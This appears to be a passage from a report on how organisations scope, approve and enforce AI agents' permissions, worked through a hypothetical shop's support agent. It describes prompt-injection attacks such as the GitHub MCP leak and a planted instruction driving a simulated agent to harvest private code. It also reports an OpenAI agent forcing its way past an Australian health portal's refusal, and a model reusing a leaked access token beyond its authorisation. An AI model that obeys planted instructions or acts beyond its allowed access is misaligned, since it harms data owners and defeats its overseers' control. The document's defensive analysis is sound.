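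A fixed envelope is also better when the agent works faster than people can review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can start long before anything visibly goes wrong. If an agent has to decide within a second whether to block a card payment, an approval that arrives a minute later is useless, and someone still has to read the request.

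Irreversible actions also favour refusal, because *L* is high and no later check can reduce it. Yan's data allow a rough comparison of the two rules. When participants had chosen "never" for a kind of action, the system blocked all 31 overreaching actions of that kind, but when they had chosen "ask", they refused only 66 of 199. A "never" rule also blocks legitimate actions, so somebody else must be able to do that work.

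A fixed envelope suits predictable work because few tasks fall outside a well-chosen scope. With the scope {a, b, c, d, e}, staff would handle only four extra exports in 200 tickets. At $30 each, these may cost less than building and staffing an approval system.

Escalation is better when the work varies and each task is worth saving. *MetaPermit* (2026) observes that policies written in advance become less useful when a task needs actions nobody anticipated. A general office assistant might need actions outside its scope in a third of its tasks, and refusing them all would leave much of the work to its user. Escalation also helps when the reviewer has information the software lacks. The head of support may remember that a whole shipment of lamps arrived broken, which makes a large refund easy to approve.

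An organisation can set different rules for different actions and times of day. The shop can have its agent ask a person about large refunds during office hours, refuse them at night, and refuse account deletions at any time.

### The dispute among practitioners

Developers already combine the two approaches. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found runtime approval in 15 production systems. Runtime approval and settings that limit an agent's scope were the most widely deployed kinds of control. People disagree about how much an organisation should rely on the approvals.

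US officials disagreed about human involvement in agents' work at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop and that his agency is taking that approach. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wants agents to have few privileges, work under continuous monitoring, and report back.

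There is a good argument for Phogat's position. No one can list every harmful action in advance, and a person can notice that an action makes no sense even if it breaks no rule. An agency that decides whether people may enter the country also has to be able to say who made each decision. A wrong decision at the border can seriously harm someone who never chose to deal with an agent.

The case for Rojas's position is that a reviewer who can't keep up provides little protection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's book, notes that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more code, and that skimming becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when a missed fault seems unlikely to matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that delegation can lose its value if a person has to confirm every action.

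The two officials may disagree less than it seems. Phogat didn't say that someone must approve every call, and Rojas's agents would hold so few privileges that their mistakes should be limited. The officials probably differ on whether the staff exist to review the remaining decisions properly. Phogat's approach catches problems that no rule anticipated if those staff exist. Otherwise, people will approve requests without reading them, and a narrow fixed scope is safer.

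Many users get neither effective human review nor a narrow scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, cites two surveys on this problem. One found that commercial agents often make users choose between tiresome manual approvals and automatic decisions with little transparency. The other concluded that existing mechanisms leave users with either approval fatigue or uncontrolled autonomy. Several newer designs try to avoid both outcomes by requiring approval only for certain actions.

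### Delegation envelopes with risk-dependent thresholds

A delegation envelope is a set of actions that an organisation authorises in advance by approving a rule. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) requires each action to fit the task, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method and lie within the agent's authority. In the paper's example, an AI travel agent may rebook a trip on its own if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Cases involving international travel, a visa risk or a larger fare increase go to a person.

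Software often has to infer from free text whether an action passes, so the answer is a probability. Armesto and Kolb let the agent perform an action *a* alone if

P(*a* passes all four tests) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action. The threshold α never falls as severity rises, but they don't specify it further.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule that can fill this gap. Like the earlier test of whether a prediction can replace a review, it weighs the expected loss against the cost of asking. If *p* is the chance that the action is right and *L* the loss if it is wrong, the agent should act alone only if

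*p* > 1 − *h*/*L*

With *h* at $10, the shop's agent could make a $50 refund alone at 80% confidence but would need 98% for a $500 refund. For an export that could cost $50,000, it would need 99.98%. No classifier in this setting can give a credible confidence score that high, so exports would always go to a person. The rule assumes that the person is always right. With *q* at 0.24, the threshold for the $50 refund falls to 74%.

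The agent shouldn't apply this threshold itself unless someone has tested how the agent behaves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when the accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half at 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons.

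Instructions helped some models. When GPT-5-mini had more time to reason and was told that an error was four times as bad as asking, it chose correctly between acting and asking in 87% of decisions, up from 65%. A small model trained to do the calculation made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the accuracy, but was right only about 84% of the time when it had to guess it. These models are now old or small, so the exact figures matter less than the variation. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic, using confidence scores checked against held-out records.

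Armesto and Kolb propose using two measures together. The over-escalation rate is the share of tasks that the agent sends to a person even though the envelope already allowed the action. The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorised actions that the agent performs without asking. An agent that always asks would score perfectly on false autonomy and still be useless. Armesto and Kolb present a framework and hypotheses but no new data, and both hold executive roles at a company that develops related systems.

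### From fixed checkpoints to conditional escalation

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint from escalation. A checkpoint stops the work at the same step every time, however confident the system is. Escalation stops it only when something about the case calls for a person, such as low confidence or contradictory information. By their definitions, the shop's rule that every export needs approval is a checkpoint.

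In one example, a public-sector organisation receives a steady stream of PDFs, emails and receipts. An agent decides which department should handle each item, writes a summary and forwards both by email. The designers first considered having an expert review the classification, summary and justification before each email went out. As the classifier improved, they expected so few misdirected items that they dropped this checkpoint from the production system. An item now goes to an expert only if the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

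Several features of this case made the change reasonable. The task was repetitive and had a clear measure of success, and the confidence scores came from an established classifier, not from the agent's own estimate. The agent's access to the organisation's records stayed narrow. Recipients could also notice a misdirected item and forward it. Safin and Balta therefore count the emails as reversible, although this is doubtful for confidential documents, because the wrong recipient may already have read them.

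The case illustrates a design but is weak evidence that it works. Safin and Balta don't report the error rate, the threshold or the share of items that still go to experts. An organisation that wants to drop a checkpoint could run the new rule alongside it for a while and count the errors that reviewers catch but the rule would have let through.

They also describe write staging, a way to make irreversible acts less risky. The agent writes a draft that takes effect only after a separate step. The shop could hold refunds in a queue for an hour before paying them. A clerk could then cancel a wrong refund, which would lower *L* and might let the agent handle more refunds without approval.

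### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson et al., October 2026) proposes giving an agent a limited budget for extra permissions. The agent can obtain permissions within that budget without asking anyone, and a person decides only when a request would exceed it.

The idea is older than AI agents. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access, with riskier access requiring more tokens. Later researchers developed similar schemes but worried that people would find the calculations burdensome or spend leftover tokens before they expired. Parkinson and colleagues argue that software can compare the token prices of many options without getting tired. But an agent has no natural reason to save its tokens, so a separate program, the issuer, has to enforce the budget.

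The agent starts with a *baseline*, a standing scope it can hold without penalty. Parkinson and colleagues call the outer limit an *envelope*, but it is different from a fixed envelope. A *ceiling* above both bans certain combinations of permissions. One ban covers the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world. If an agent has held permissions involving two of these during a session, it can't get the third, even if it has given the first two back, because it may remember what it read.

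The issuer lends each extra permission for a limited time, called a lease. The cost per minute of all the leased permissions is

cost rate = *s* · Σ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the power of permission *i*, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *s* rises as the agent approaches a banned combination, from 1.5 with one of the three properties to 3 with two. The factor *h*ᵢ, unrelated to the *h* above, starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. More powerful permissions also have shorter leases, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent sees these prices when it plans and can return a permission early to save money.

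The budget refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. If a request fits the envelope and the ceiling but the budget can't pay for it, the owner receives a request and can grant a top-up. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws every leased permission. This limits how much extra authority the agent can hold, whatever it does. Let *e*(*t*) be the total power of its leased permissions at time *t*, *b* the budget at the start, *r* the amount that refills per minute and Δ the sum of any top-ups. Over *T* minutes,

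∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* ≤ *b* + *rT* + Δ

The limit holds because the agent uses at least *e*(*t*) budget units per minute (*s* and *h*ᵢ are never below 1) and can't use more than it started with plus what it received. With a full budget of 600 and a refill of 5 per minute, the limit for an hour without top-ups is 900. The agent can therefore hold an average of at most 15 read permissions, or five write permissions, over the hour. In practice the limit can be slightly higher, because withdrawing a credential takes time.

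Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the system with a simulated coding agent that uses these numbers. In one task, the agent has to fix a failing build. It pays 1.5 units per minute to read the code, finds the fault after six minutes, and then pays 14 per minute for read and write access together. After another six minutes it finishes and returns both permissions, having spent 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

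In another task, the agent is supposed to summarise some public issues, but a planted instruction tells it to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests read access to one private repository per minute, and its cost rate climbs from 3.5 to 49.3. It gets access to eight repositories before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request that ends up covering 22 repositories. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight.

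By then the agent has held each repository for 11 to 18 minutes, which is long enough to copy its contents, so the budget does little to protect the code from being read. The ceiling prevents publication by blocking the agent from writing to a public repository, because the agent has already handled untrusted input and private data. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound limits exposure rather than harm. They recommend either banning any permission whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

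The proposal has other weaknesses. An attacker can drain the budget to block legitimate work, and the prices may reveal which files are sensitive. The ceiling can also stop honest tasks, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception. The guarantees hold only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer, which is hard to arrange when tools keep their own credentials.

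Elastic least privilege has not yet been tested empirically. Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to make the mechanism visible, and they programmed the simulated agent to respond to prices. They suggest comparing four groups of real agents: one without any signal, one told to prefer low privilege, one that sees prices, and one that sees prices and has an enforced budget. If agents ignore the prices or abandon useful tasks to spend less, the budget would still limit their authority but would spare people fewer requests than the simulation suggests.

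## Preparing for unanticipated and adversarial tasks

The shop's scope {a, b, c, d, e} covers 97.5% of past tickets. Future tickets may contain the same requests in different proportions, a request unlike any in the records, or a request written to misuse the agent. When only the proportions change, past frequencies still give a firm limit on the share of tickets the scope doesn't cover. They are much less helpful for new kinds of requests, and can be misleading when there is an attacker.

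### When the mix of tasks changes

Let *P* be the distribution of past tasks and *Q* that of future ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks *A*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σ |*P*(*t*) − *Q*(*t*)|

The tasks that a scope doesn't cover form one such set. If the distance is at most ρ, it follows that

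*Q*(uncovered) ≤ *P*(uncovered) + ρ

With ρ at 0.10, the shop's uncovered-ticket rate of 2.5% becomes at most 12.5%. At 800 tickets a year, that means up to 100 uncovered tickets instead of 20.

The share rises by the full ρ only if all the changed tickets fall outside the scope, for example if 20 of every 200 tickets change from order questions to data exports. If those 20 become address changes instead, the share stays at 2.5%. The 2.5% is only an estimate. The bound is 15.2% when calculated from the 5.2% limit that 200 new tickets would support.

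The shop can estimate ρ by comparing two periods. Suppose the next 200 tickets include 16 fewer order questions, eight more address changes and eight more exports. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 16, so the distance is 16/200, or 8%. The bound is then 10.5% uncovered, and the actual figure is 13/200, or 6.5%. But two samples of 200 from an unchanged mix would differ by about 6% by chance, so 8% is weak evidence of any change. The bound is most useful for planning. If the staff could handle 100 requests a year, the shop could keep its scope through a 10% shift.

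### Tasks of a kind nobody has recorded

If a new kind of task needs a permission outside the scope, the enforcement system blocks the call or escalates it to a person, as it would for any other task. A new task is harder to handle when it needs only permissions the agent already has. Suppose a manufacturer announces that a lamp can catch fire, and a manager tells the agent to write to all 4,000 buyers. The agent needs to read orders (b) and send messages (c), so the task is covered under the coverage formula. But the shop would surely want someone to check the list and the wording before the messages go out.

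Finer permissions help here. If b covers only the order that a ticket concerns, the agent has to ask as soon as it tries to read another customer's order. New tools should also stay beyond the outer limit until someone assigns them a severity weight. These restrictions cause delay, which matters in a recall, so the shop might prepare an emergency procedure.

An incident in Australia shows how far an agent can overreach without an attacker. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

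An OpenAI agent found a way around an Australian health portal's refusal of its request, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. In an email to the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI wrote that the model had used the public reporting interface to make the server run instructions, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

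No one has identified an attacker. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). In November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Public knowledge of what the agent did therefore comes largely from OpenAI's description.

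Many ordinary limits would have failed. Withholding credentials wouldn't have helped, because the agent used none. A list of approved websites would probably have included the portal, an obvious source for research on medical spending. A ban on changing data might also have failed, because the instructions went through an interface meant for requesting reports.

To prevent the incident, the scope would have had to limit what the agent could send. For example, the agent could choose a report, a period and an item from fixed lists, and separate software could build the request. The agent could also work from a downloaded copy of the published tables, with no live connection. Another rule could send the task to a person whenever an outside site refuses access, which might have stopped the agent at the first institute.

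Each of these limits has drawbacks. Someone has to build a form for every site, and an agent confined to prepared sites is much less capable at research. Websites also block automated visitors for trivial reasons, so a rule about refusals would raise many false alarms. But without these limits, an agent with open web access can do whatever it can get any public server to do.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised. Access to a server that requires no credential does not establish this either. In a separate incident that OpenAI describes, the UK's AI Security Institute authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to attack only a simulated network, but the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The institute had not told its agents how they could use the open internet, which it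 names as a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions might have helped in both cases, but only an external check could have enforced them.

### When an attacker chooses the task

One hostile ticket in 200 changes the mix by only 0.5%, so coverage hardly changes, but the expected loss can rise a lot. By the same reasoning as before, if the loss per ticket never exceeds *L*max, the average loss can rise by as much as ρ*L*max. If a leak could cost $50,000, that is $250 per ticket, or $50,000 over 200 tickets.

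Attacks on the export tool can be common even if honest customers rarely ask for an export, because an attacker looks at what the agent can do and picks whatever benefits them most. So although the agent's usefulness is still an average over honest tasks, its exposure is the worst outcome someone can reach within its scope.

Suppose the shop lists the attacks possible in one session and the loss from each. The losses here are invented. Every attack needs permission *a*, because the hostile text arrives in a ticket.

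| Outcome *o* | Permissions needed, *K*(*o*) | Loss, *L*(*o*) |
|---|---|---|
| send a customer's order details to a stranger | a, b, c | $100 |
| redirect a parcel | a, b, e | $300 |
| pay an undeserved refund | a, b, d | $500 |
| delete an account | a, g | $2,000 |
| send customer data to a stranger | a, c, f | $50,000 |

The shop then looks for the scope with the smallest worst loss that still covers enough honest tasks:

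min over *S* of max { *L*(*o*) : *K*(*o*) ⊆ *S* }, subject to *P*(*R*(*t*) ⊆ *S*) ≥ 1 − ε

This is a min–max problem, because the shop minimises what the attacker maximises. Checking all 128 possible scopes gives these results.

| Coverage required | Best scope | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | a, b, c | $100 |
| 85% | a, b, c, e | $300 |
| 97.5% | a, b, c, d, e | $500 |
| 98% | a, b, c, d, e, g | $2,000 |
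| 99.5% | a, b, c, d, e, f | $50,000 |

At 97.5% coverage, the answer is the scope the shop already had. Above that, deletion (g) is added before exports (f). On the earlier frontier, f came first because both have a weight of 3 and more tickets need f. If honest customers asked for exports ten times as often, the coverage figures would change but the $50,000 would not.

A combination ban does better than any single scope in the table. The shop can give the agent {a, b, c, d, e} for most tickets and {a, b, f} for exports, so it never holds c and f together. This covers 199 of the 200 tickets with a worst-case loss of $500. It works only if exports go nowhere except the account owner's download page and each session starts with no memory of the last.

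If the shop can guess how many attacks to expect, it can put a price on exposure instead of fixing the coverage. With *N*(*S*) uncovered tickets at $10 each and *m* attacks per 200 tickets, it minimises

10 · *N*(*S*) + *m* · max { *L*(*o*) : *K*(*o*) ⊆ *S* }

Letting the agent issue refunds without approval then saves $250 in staff time but costs an extra $200 per attack. It is worthwhile unless more than one ticket in 160 is an attack.

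The calculation covers only the outcomes that someone thought to list, and it assumes that reviewers never approve an attack. Since they sometimes do, the shop should repeat the calculation for the outer limit, *O* = {a, b, c, d, e, f}. The worst loss is then $50,000, unless c and f stay banned no matter who approves them.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Severity weights would not have revealed the danger of combining c and f. The set {a, c, f} weighs 6 and {a, b, c, d, e} weighs 9, yet an attacker could cause a hundred times as much loss with the lighter set. If losses added up, an attacker would do the most damage by misusing every permission in the scope, and *w*(*S*) would measure the worst case correctly. It no longer does when a loss requires several permissions at once.

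The best-known dangerous combination of agent capabilities is the lethal trifecta. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, defines it as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A language model receives all its text as one sequence and can't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's. If an agent has all three capabilities, a stranger can use text it reads to make it fetch private data and send it out. The data can leave through an email, a web request, a loaded image or a link for the user to click.

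Willison doubts that filters can solve this and points out that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If each new wording independently had a 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated such an attack on test repositories. The user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the attacker filed one containing instructions for an agent. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed code change on the public one. This included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

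The attack relied on ordinary permissions, not a bug in the GitHub server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server works through the user's own account. An administrator who reviewed the permissions to read issues, read private code and propose changes one by one might well approve each. The application asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

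Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has read the issues in the public repository, any call to a private one fails. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as comparing or moving code. It would not prevent a leak through a separate web tool, because it checks only repository calls. Invariant Labs sells software for finding these attacks. The single demonstration shows that a model with recent safety training could be hijacked this way, but not how often such attacks succeed.

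Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. A person or some other reliable check has to validate its actions. Property [C] is broader than Willison's version because it includes any change of state. An attacker can do harm by deleting records or paying out money without getting any data out.

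Meta gives an example of each pair. A travel assistant reads the web and holds its user's details, so a person confirms every booking. A web research agent reads from and sends to the web freely, so it runs in a sandbox with no private data. An internal coding agent can change production systems, so it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also switch pairs during a session, for example by searching the internet first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

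Applied strictly, the rule would require a person to supervise almost every ticket. Even {a, b, c} has all three properties, because the agent reads strangers' tickets, sees order data and sends messages. Limits on arguments can block the attack with less human work. If the agent can read only orders that belong to the ticket's author, and reply only to that customer's registered address, the worst result of a hijacked order question is that a customer receives her own data. Refunds can also be limited to the card used for the purchase. These limits don't stop a customer from lying about a broken lamp, but that kind of fraud existed before agents.

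Bans also need careful wording, since those in Noyan's test blocked many legitimate tasks because they were based on the permissions an agent held instead of those it had used. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. It presents the rule as an addition to least privilege, since the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excess permissions.

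### Authority spread over several agents

A ban on combining permissions within one session fails if a second agent holds the missing permission. Suppose the shop adds a privacy agent that can export data but can't send messages. The support agent writes notes that the privacy agent reads, and the privacy agent saves files in a folder that the support agent can open. An instruction planted in a note could make the privacy agent export data, which the support agent could then send out in a reply, even though neither agent held both c and f.

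Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. The method treats the organisation as a tree of departments, teams and resources. The distance between two actions on different resources is

*d* = *F* · 2^−(2*D*+1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. For example, if Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is one level below the top, and *F* is 1.75, the distance between an action in Finance and one in Engineering is 1.75/8, or about 0.22.

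Parisel then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For shared resources, the arrow counts only if the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read reaches a threshold θ. An agent's effective authority is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents along the arrows can do. The method flags three kinds of combination:

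- An agent can approve another agent's access and can also influence that agent.
- An agent can influence the one that decides on its own access.
- A chain of influence connects areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

In Parisel's worked example, a requesting agent writes evidence to a queue, which a deciding agent reads before approving the release. Each agent stays within its own limit, but the method flags the pair because the requester can shape the evidence used to approve its own request. An organisation satisfies least autonomy when every agent's effective authority stays within a set span, someone has explicitly allowed each arrow, and no flagged combination remains.

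The threshold can miss connections between agents whose actions are close together. In the example, θ is about 0.22. If the requester and the decider both worked only inside Finance, the distance between their actions would be at most 0.055, and the method would draw no arrow. It could therefore miss the connection between a refund agent and the agent that approves its refunds. The shop has few agents, so it could set θ to zero and examine every connection.

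The method also ignores timing, and it assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it. People have to supply the tree, the sensitivity labels and the list of who approves what. Parisel offers no empirical test, so it is unknown how many of the flagged combinations would be dangerous in practice. For the shop, the practical step is to apply the ban on c and f to everything an agent can bring about through others. The drawback is that a person has to carry requests between the two agents.

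### Capping what a whole fleet can lose

The min–max calculation covered a single session, but an attacker can send many tickets, and one planted text can reach many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) examines how losses add up when every action passes its own check. In its simulation, 50 purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable loss. A price alert prompts all the agents to try to buy at once.

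When each agent had its own limit, the checks approved every purchase, and the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the tolerance, while a fleet of a thousand exceeded it by a factor of 48.

Mohammadi's remedy is a shared account. Before each action, software outside the agents charges the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other repairs. It blocks the action if

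reserved + committed + new charge > budget

The software checks this for the agent, its workflow and the whole company. In the simulation, it charged 52% of the purchase price, a level that the actual loss exceeds only 5% of the time. A $15,000 order therefore used $7,800 of the budget, and about 32 such orders fitted into $250,000. No run exceeded the tolerance at any fleet size. Splitting a large order into small ones didn't help an attacker much. The shared budget let through $459,000 of a $1.5 million transfer split into pieces, whereas separate limits let through all of it.

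The budget holds up legitimate work during a rush. It allowed only 14% of the purchases that the alert triggered, and once it was spent, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored later activity to 93% but added $75,000 of recorded exposure.

The protection also depends on correct prices. The fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs when the software charged half the right amount, and in 77% when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable. It did so in 59% when the alert also made purchases harder to reverse, because the software calculated charges as if losses were independent. Mohammadi considers this the main unsolved problem.

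Losses in a fleet of agents are unlikely to be independent. Mohammadi examined runs from AgentDojo in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them carried out the same external action. One successful planted instruction may therefore work on most of a fleet, although these are benchmark runs and the figure may be lower for agents with better defences.

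*The Controllability Trap* (2026) had proposed a simpler budget for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible), and an agent needs fresh human authorisation when its running total reaches a limit. Mohammadi argues that adding up scores suits a few supervised agents but not a large fleet with shared triggers. The budget in elastic least privilege limits how much authority an agent holds over time, rather than how much money its actions can lose.

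A simple daily cap is enough for the shop. The shop pays about 100 refunds a year, so a cap of $500 a day across all copies of the agent would rarely delay an honest customer. It would also limit an attacker with fifty accounts to $500 a day in total. A dollar cap suits customer data less well, because paying money later can't undo a leak.

### Attacks on the choice of scope

If the shop recomputes its scope from recent tickets, an attacker can also send requests that make a dangerous permission look necessary, then exploit it once it is granted. Under the earlier rule that weighed uncovered tickets against weight with *p* = 5, f enters the scope once more than 15 tickets need it. Four already do, so 12 more would be enough. Under the conformal rule with its 3% target, one extra export would be enough. Careful labelling doesn't catch this, because each planted ticket really needs f.

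The shop can count each customer once, so the attacker has to maintain many accounts with real purchases. It can also require that a permission still be worth its weight after losing a certain number of supporting records. That margin also delays legitimate changes. With a margin of ten records, the 25 refund tickets would count as 15, which is exactly the break-even point for d. It makes more sense to reserve the margin for permissions like f and have a person approve any widening that includes them.

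Fraudulent requests that look routine can succeed within the agent's existing scope. Someone who claims a $40 refund on each of 20 accounts stays under a $50 limit every time, and no single claim looks unusual to the software or a reviewer. The shop can check facts that the customer doesn't control, such as the courier's delivery record, and look for claims that share a card or an address. Randomly auditing one refund in ten would also have an 88% chance of catching at least one of the 20, though the shop might already have lost $800. For 100 refunds a year, this means ten reviews and some annoyance to honest customers.

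An attacker can also wear out the reviewer by sending many harmless requests and hiding a harmful one among them. In the earlier calculation, the retailer's reviewer approves a share *q* = 0.2 + 0.004*n* of harmful requests after *n* requests in a day. That share is about 22% with four requests and rises to about 62% if an attacker adds 100. The slope is invented, but there were also fewer refusals after many prompts in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

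The obvious defence is to limit how many requests can reach a person, with a separate allowance for each customer, and to deny the rest. Mohammadi likewise wants human re-authorisation to be rate-limited and audited, because attackers would next target any unlimited way around the budget. But a limit lets an attacker fill the queue and keep honest customers from getting an answer. Separate allowances reduce this problem, but they delay anyone with several genuine requests.

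The agent may also press for more authority. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the research organisation Apollo Research, warn that future, highly advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting extra permissions. A shop clerk persuaded by the agent can approve anything inside the outer limit, but can't extend that limit or lift a combination ban. The shop should therefore use those two rules to prevent any loss it couldn't absorb, and accept that a few legitimate requests will have to wait for a policy change.

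## Enforcing, testing and revising the scope in operation

A scope limits the shop's agent only if every tool call goes through a check that the agent can't change or avoid. The natural place for this check is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools.

### A check at every call

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway of this kind. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it intercepts every action that passes through it and decides outside the agent's code whether to allow it. A call goes ahead only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it (AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*). A newly connected tool therefore stays blocked until someone grants access to it. Because forbidding policies take priority, no later grant can accidentally cancel the shop's ban on holding c and f together. To apply that ban, though, the gateway has to keep a record of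 what the agent has already done in the session.

The gateway also has to check what a call will access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a system called ZTAC that identifies a call's target before deciding whether to allow it, then confirms that the operation reaches the same target when it runs. Without the second step, a file name that pointed to a harmless report during the check could point to a customer list when the operation runs.

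Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a check fails. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. If a ticket takes three minutes, even a 15-minute credential leaves 12 minutes of unneeded access. The shop should therefore revoke the credential when the ticket closes and treat expiry as a fallback.

### Ways around the check

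A tool can contain its own credential. Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool stores a database password that also allows changes. The gateway approves a call to read an order, but it can't monitor what the tool does with the password. NIST observes that giving an agent long-lived keys is often the fastest way to get a trial running, and such keys probably tend to remain in the finished product. The shop should limit each tool's database account to what the tool is supposed to do.

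Sub-agents open another route if they have separate credentials or connect to tools directly. Surapani and colleagues want authority to shrink each time one agent delegates to another, and every call to carry a record of the whole chain, starting with the person who made the request. A sub-agent that summarises an order would then receive b but not d.

People also lend agents their own accounts. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the most pressing threat to agent systems was the widespread sharing of passwords, keys and session cookies. If a clerk gives an agent her login, its actions are logged as hers. Shared service accounts cause a similar problem. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Immuta's security chief, Michael Scott, points out that if a log shows only that a service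 account read sensitive data, nobody can tell from it who authorised the access or why. Immuta sells data-access controls, so he has an interest in the problem, but any firm can check its own logs for it.

The shop can look for all these routes by comparing records. If the payment company lists a refund that appears in neither the gateway's log nor the clerks' records, somebody or something bypassed the gateway. Blocking the agent's direct network access also helps, because an agent can misuse a public website without a credential, as happened in the Australian incident.

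### Rolling out the scope in stages

If the agent has so far held all seven permissions, switching to the new scope all at once could block legitimate work because of a badly written rule. For example, the rule that an order must belong to the ticket's author would block a legitimate request from a customer who writes from a second email address. The shop can find such faults by enforcing the scope in stages.

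| Stage | What the gateway does | Test that ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | records what it would have refused or escalated | in 200 tickets, at most nine fall outside the scope, and someone has explained each one |
| Low-severity tasks | enforces the scope on order questions and address changes | 100 such tickets in a row without a wrong refusal |
| All tasks | enforces the scope everywhere | the next 200 tickets pass the drift check described below |

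The outer limit and the ban on c and f should apply from the first day, because log-only mode would let a leak through, which the shop can't accept. Starting with low-severity tasks makes sense because a wrong refusal there does little harm, and the strictest limits already cover the worst outcomes. If 100 tickets pass without a wrong refusal, the earlier binomial calculation supports an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of wrong refusals.

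AWS's log-only mode runs a draft policy on real requests without affecting them and counts the decisions the policy would have changed. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as the sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. For the shop's scope, a count of zero would more likely mean that some calls bypass the gateway, because the scope should catch about five tickets in 200. If that rate is right, the chance of catching none in 200 is only 0.7%.

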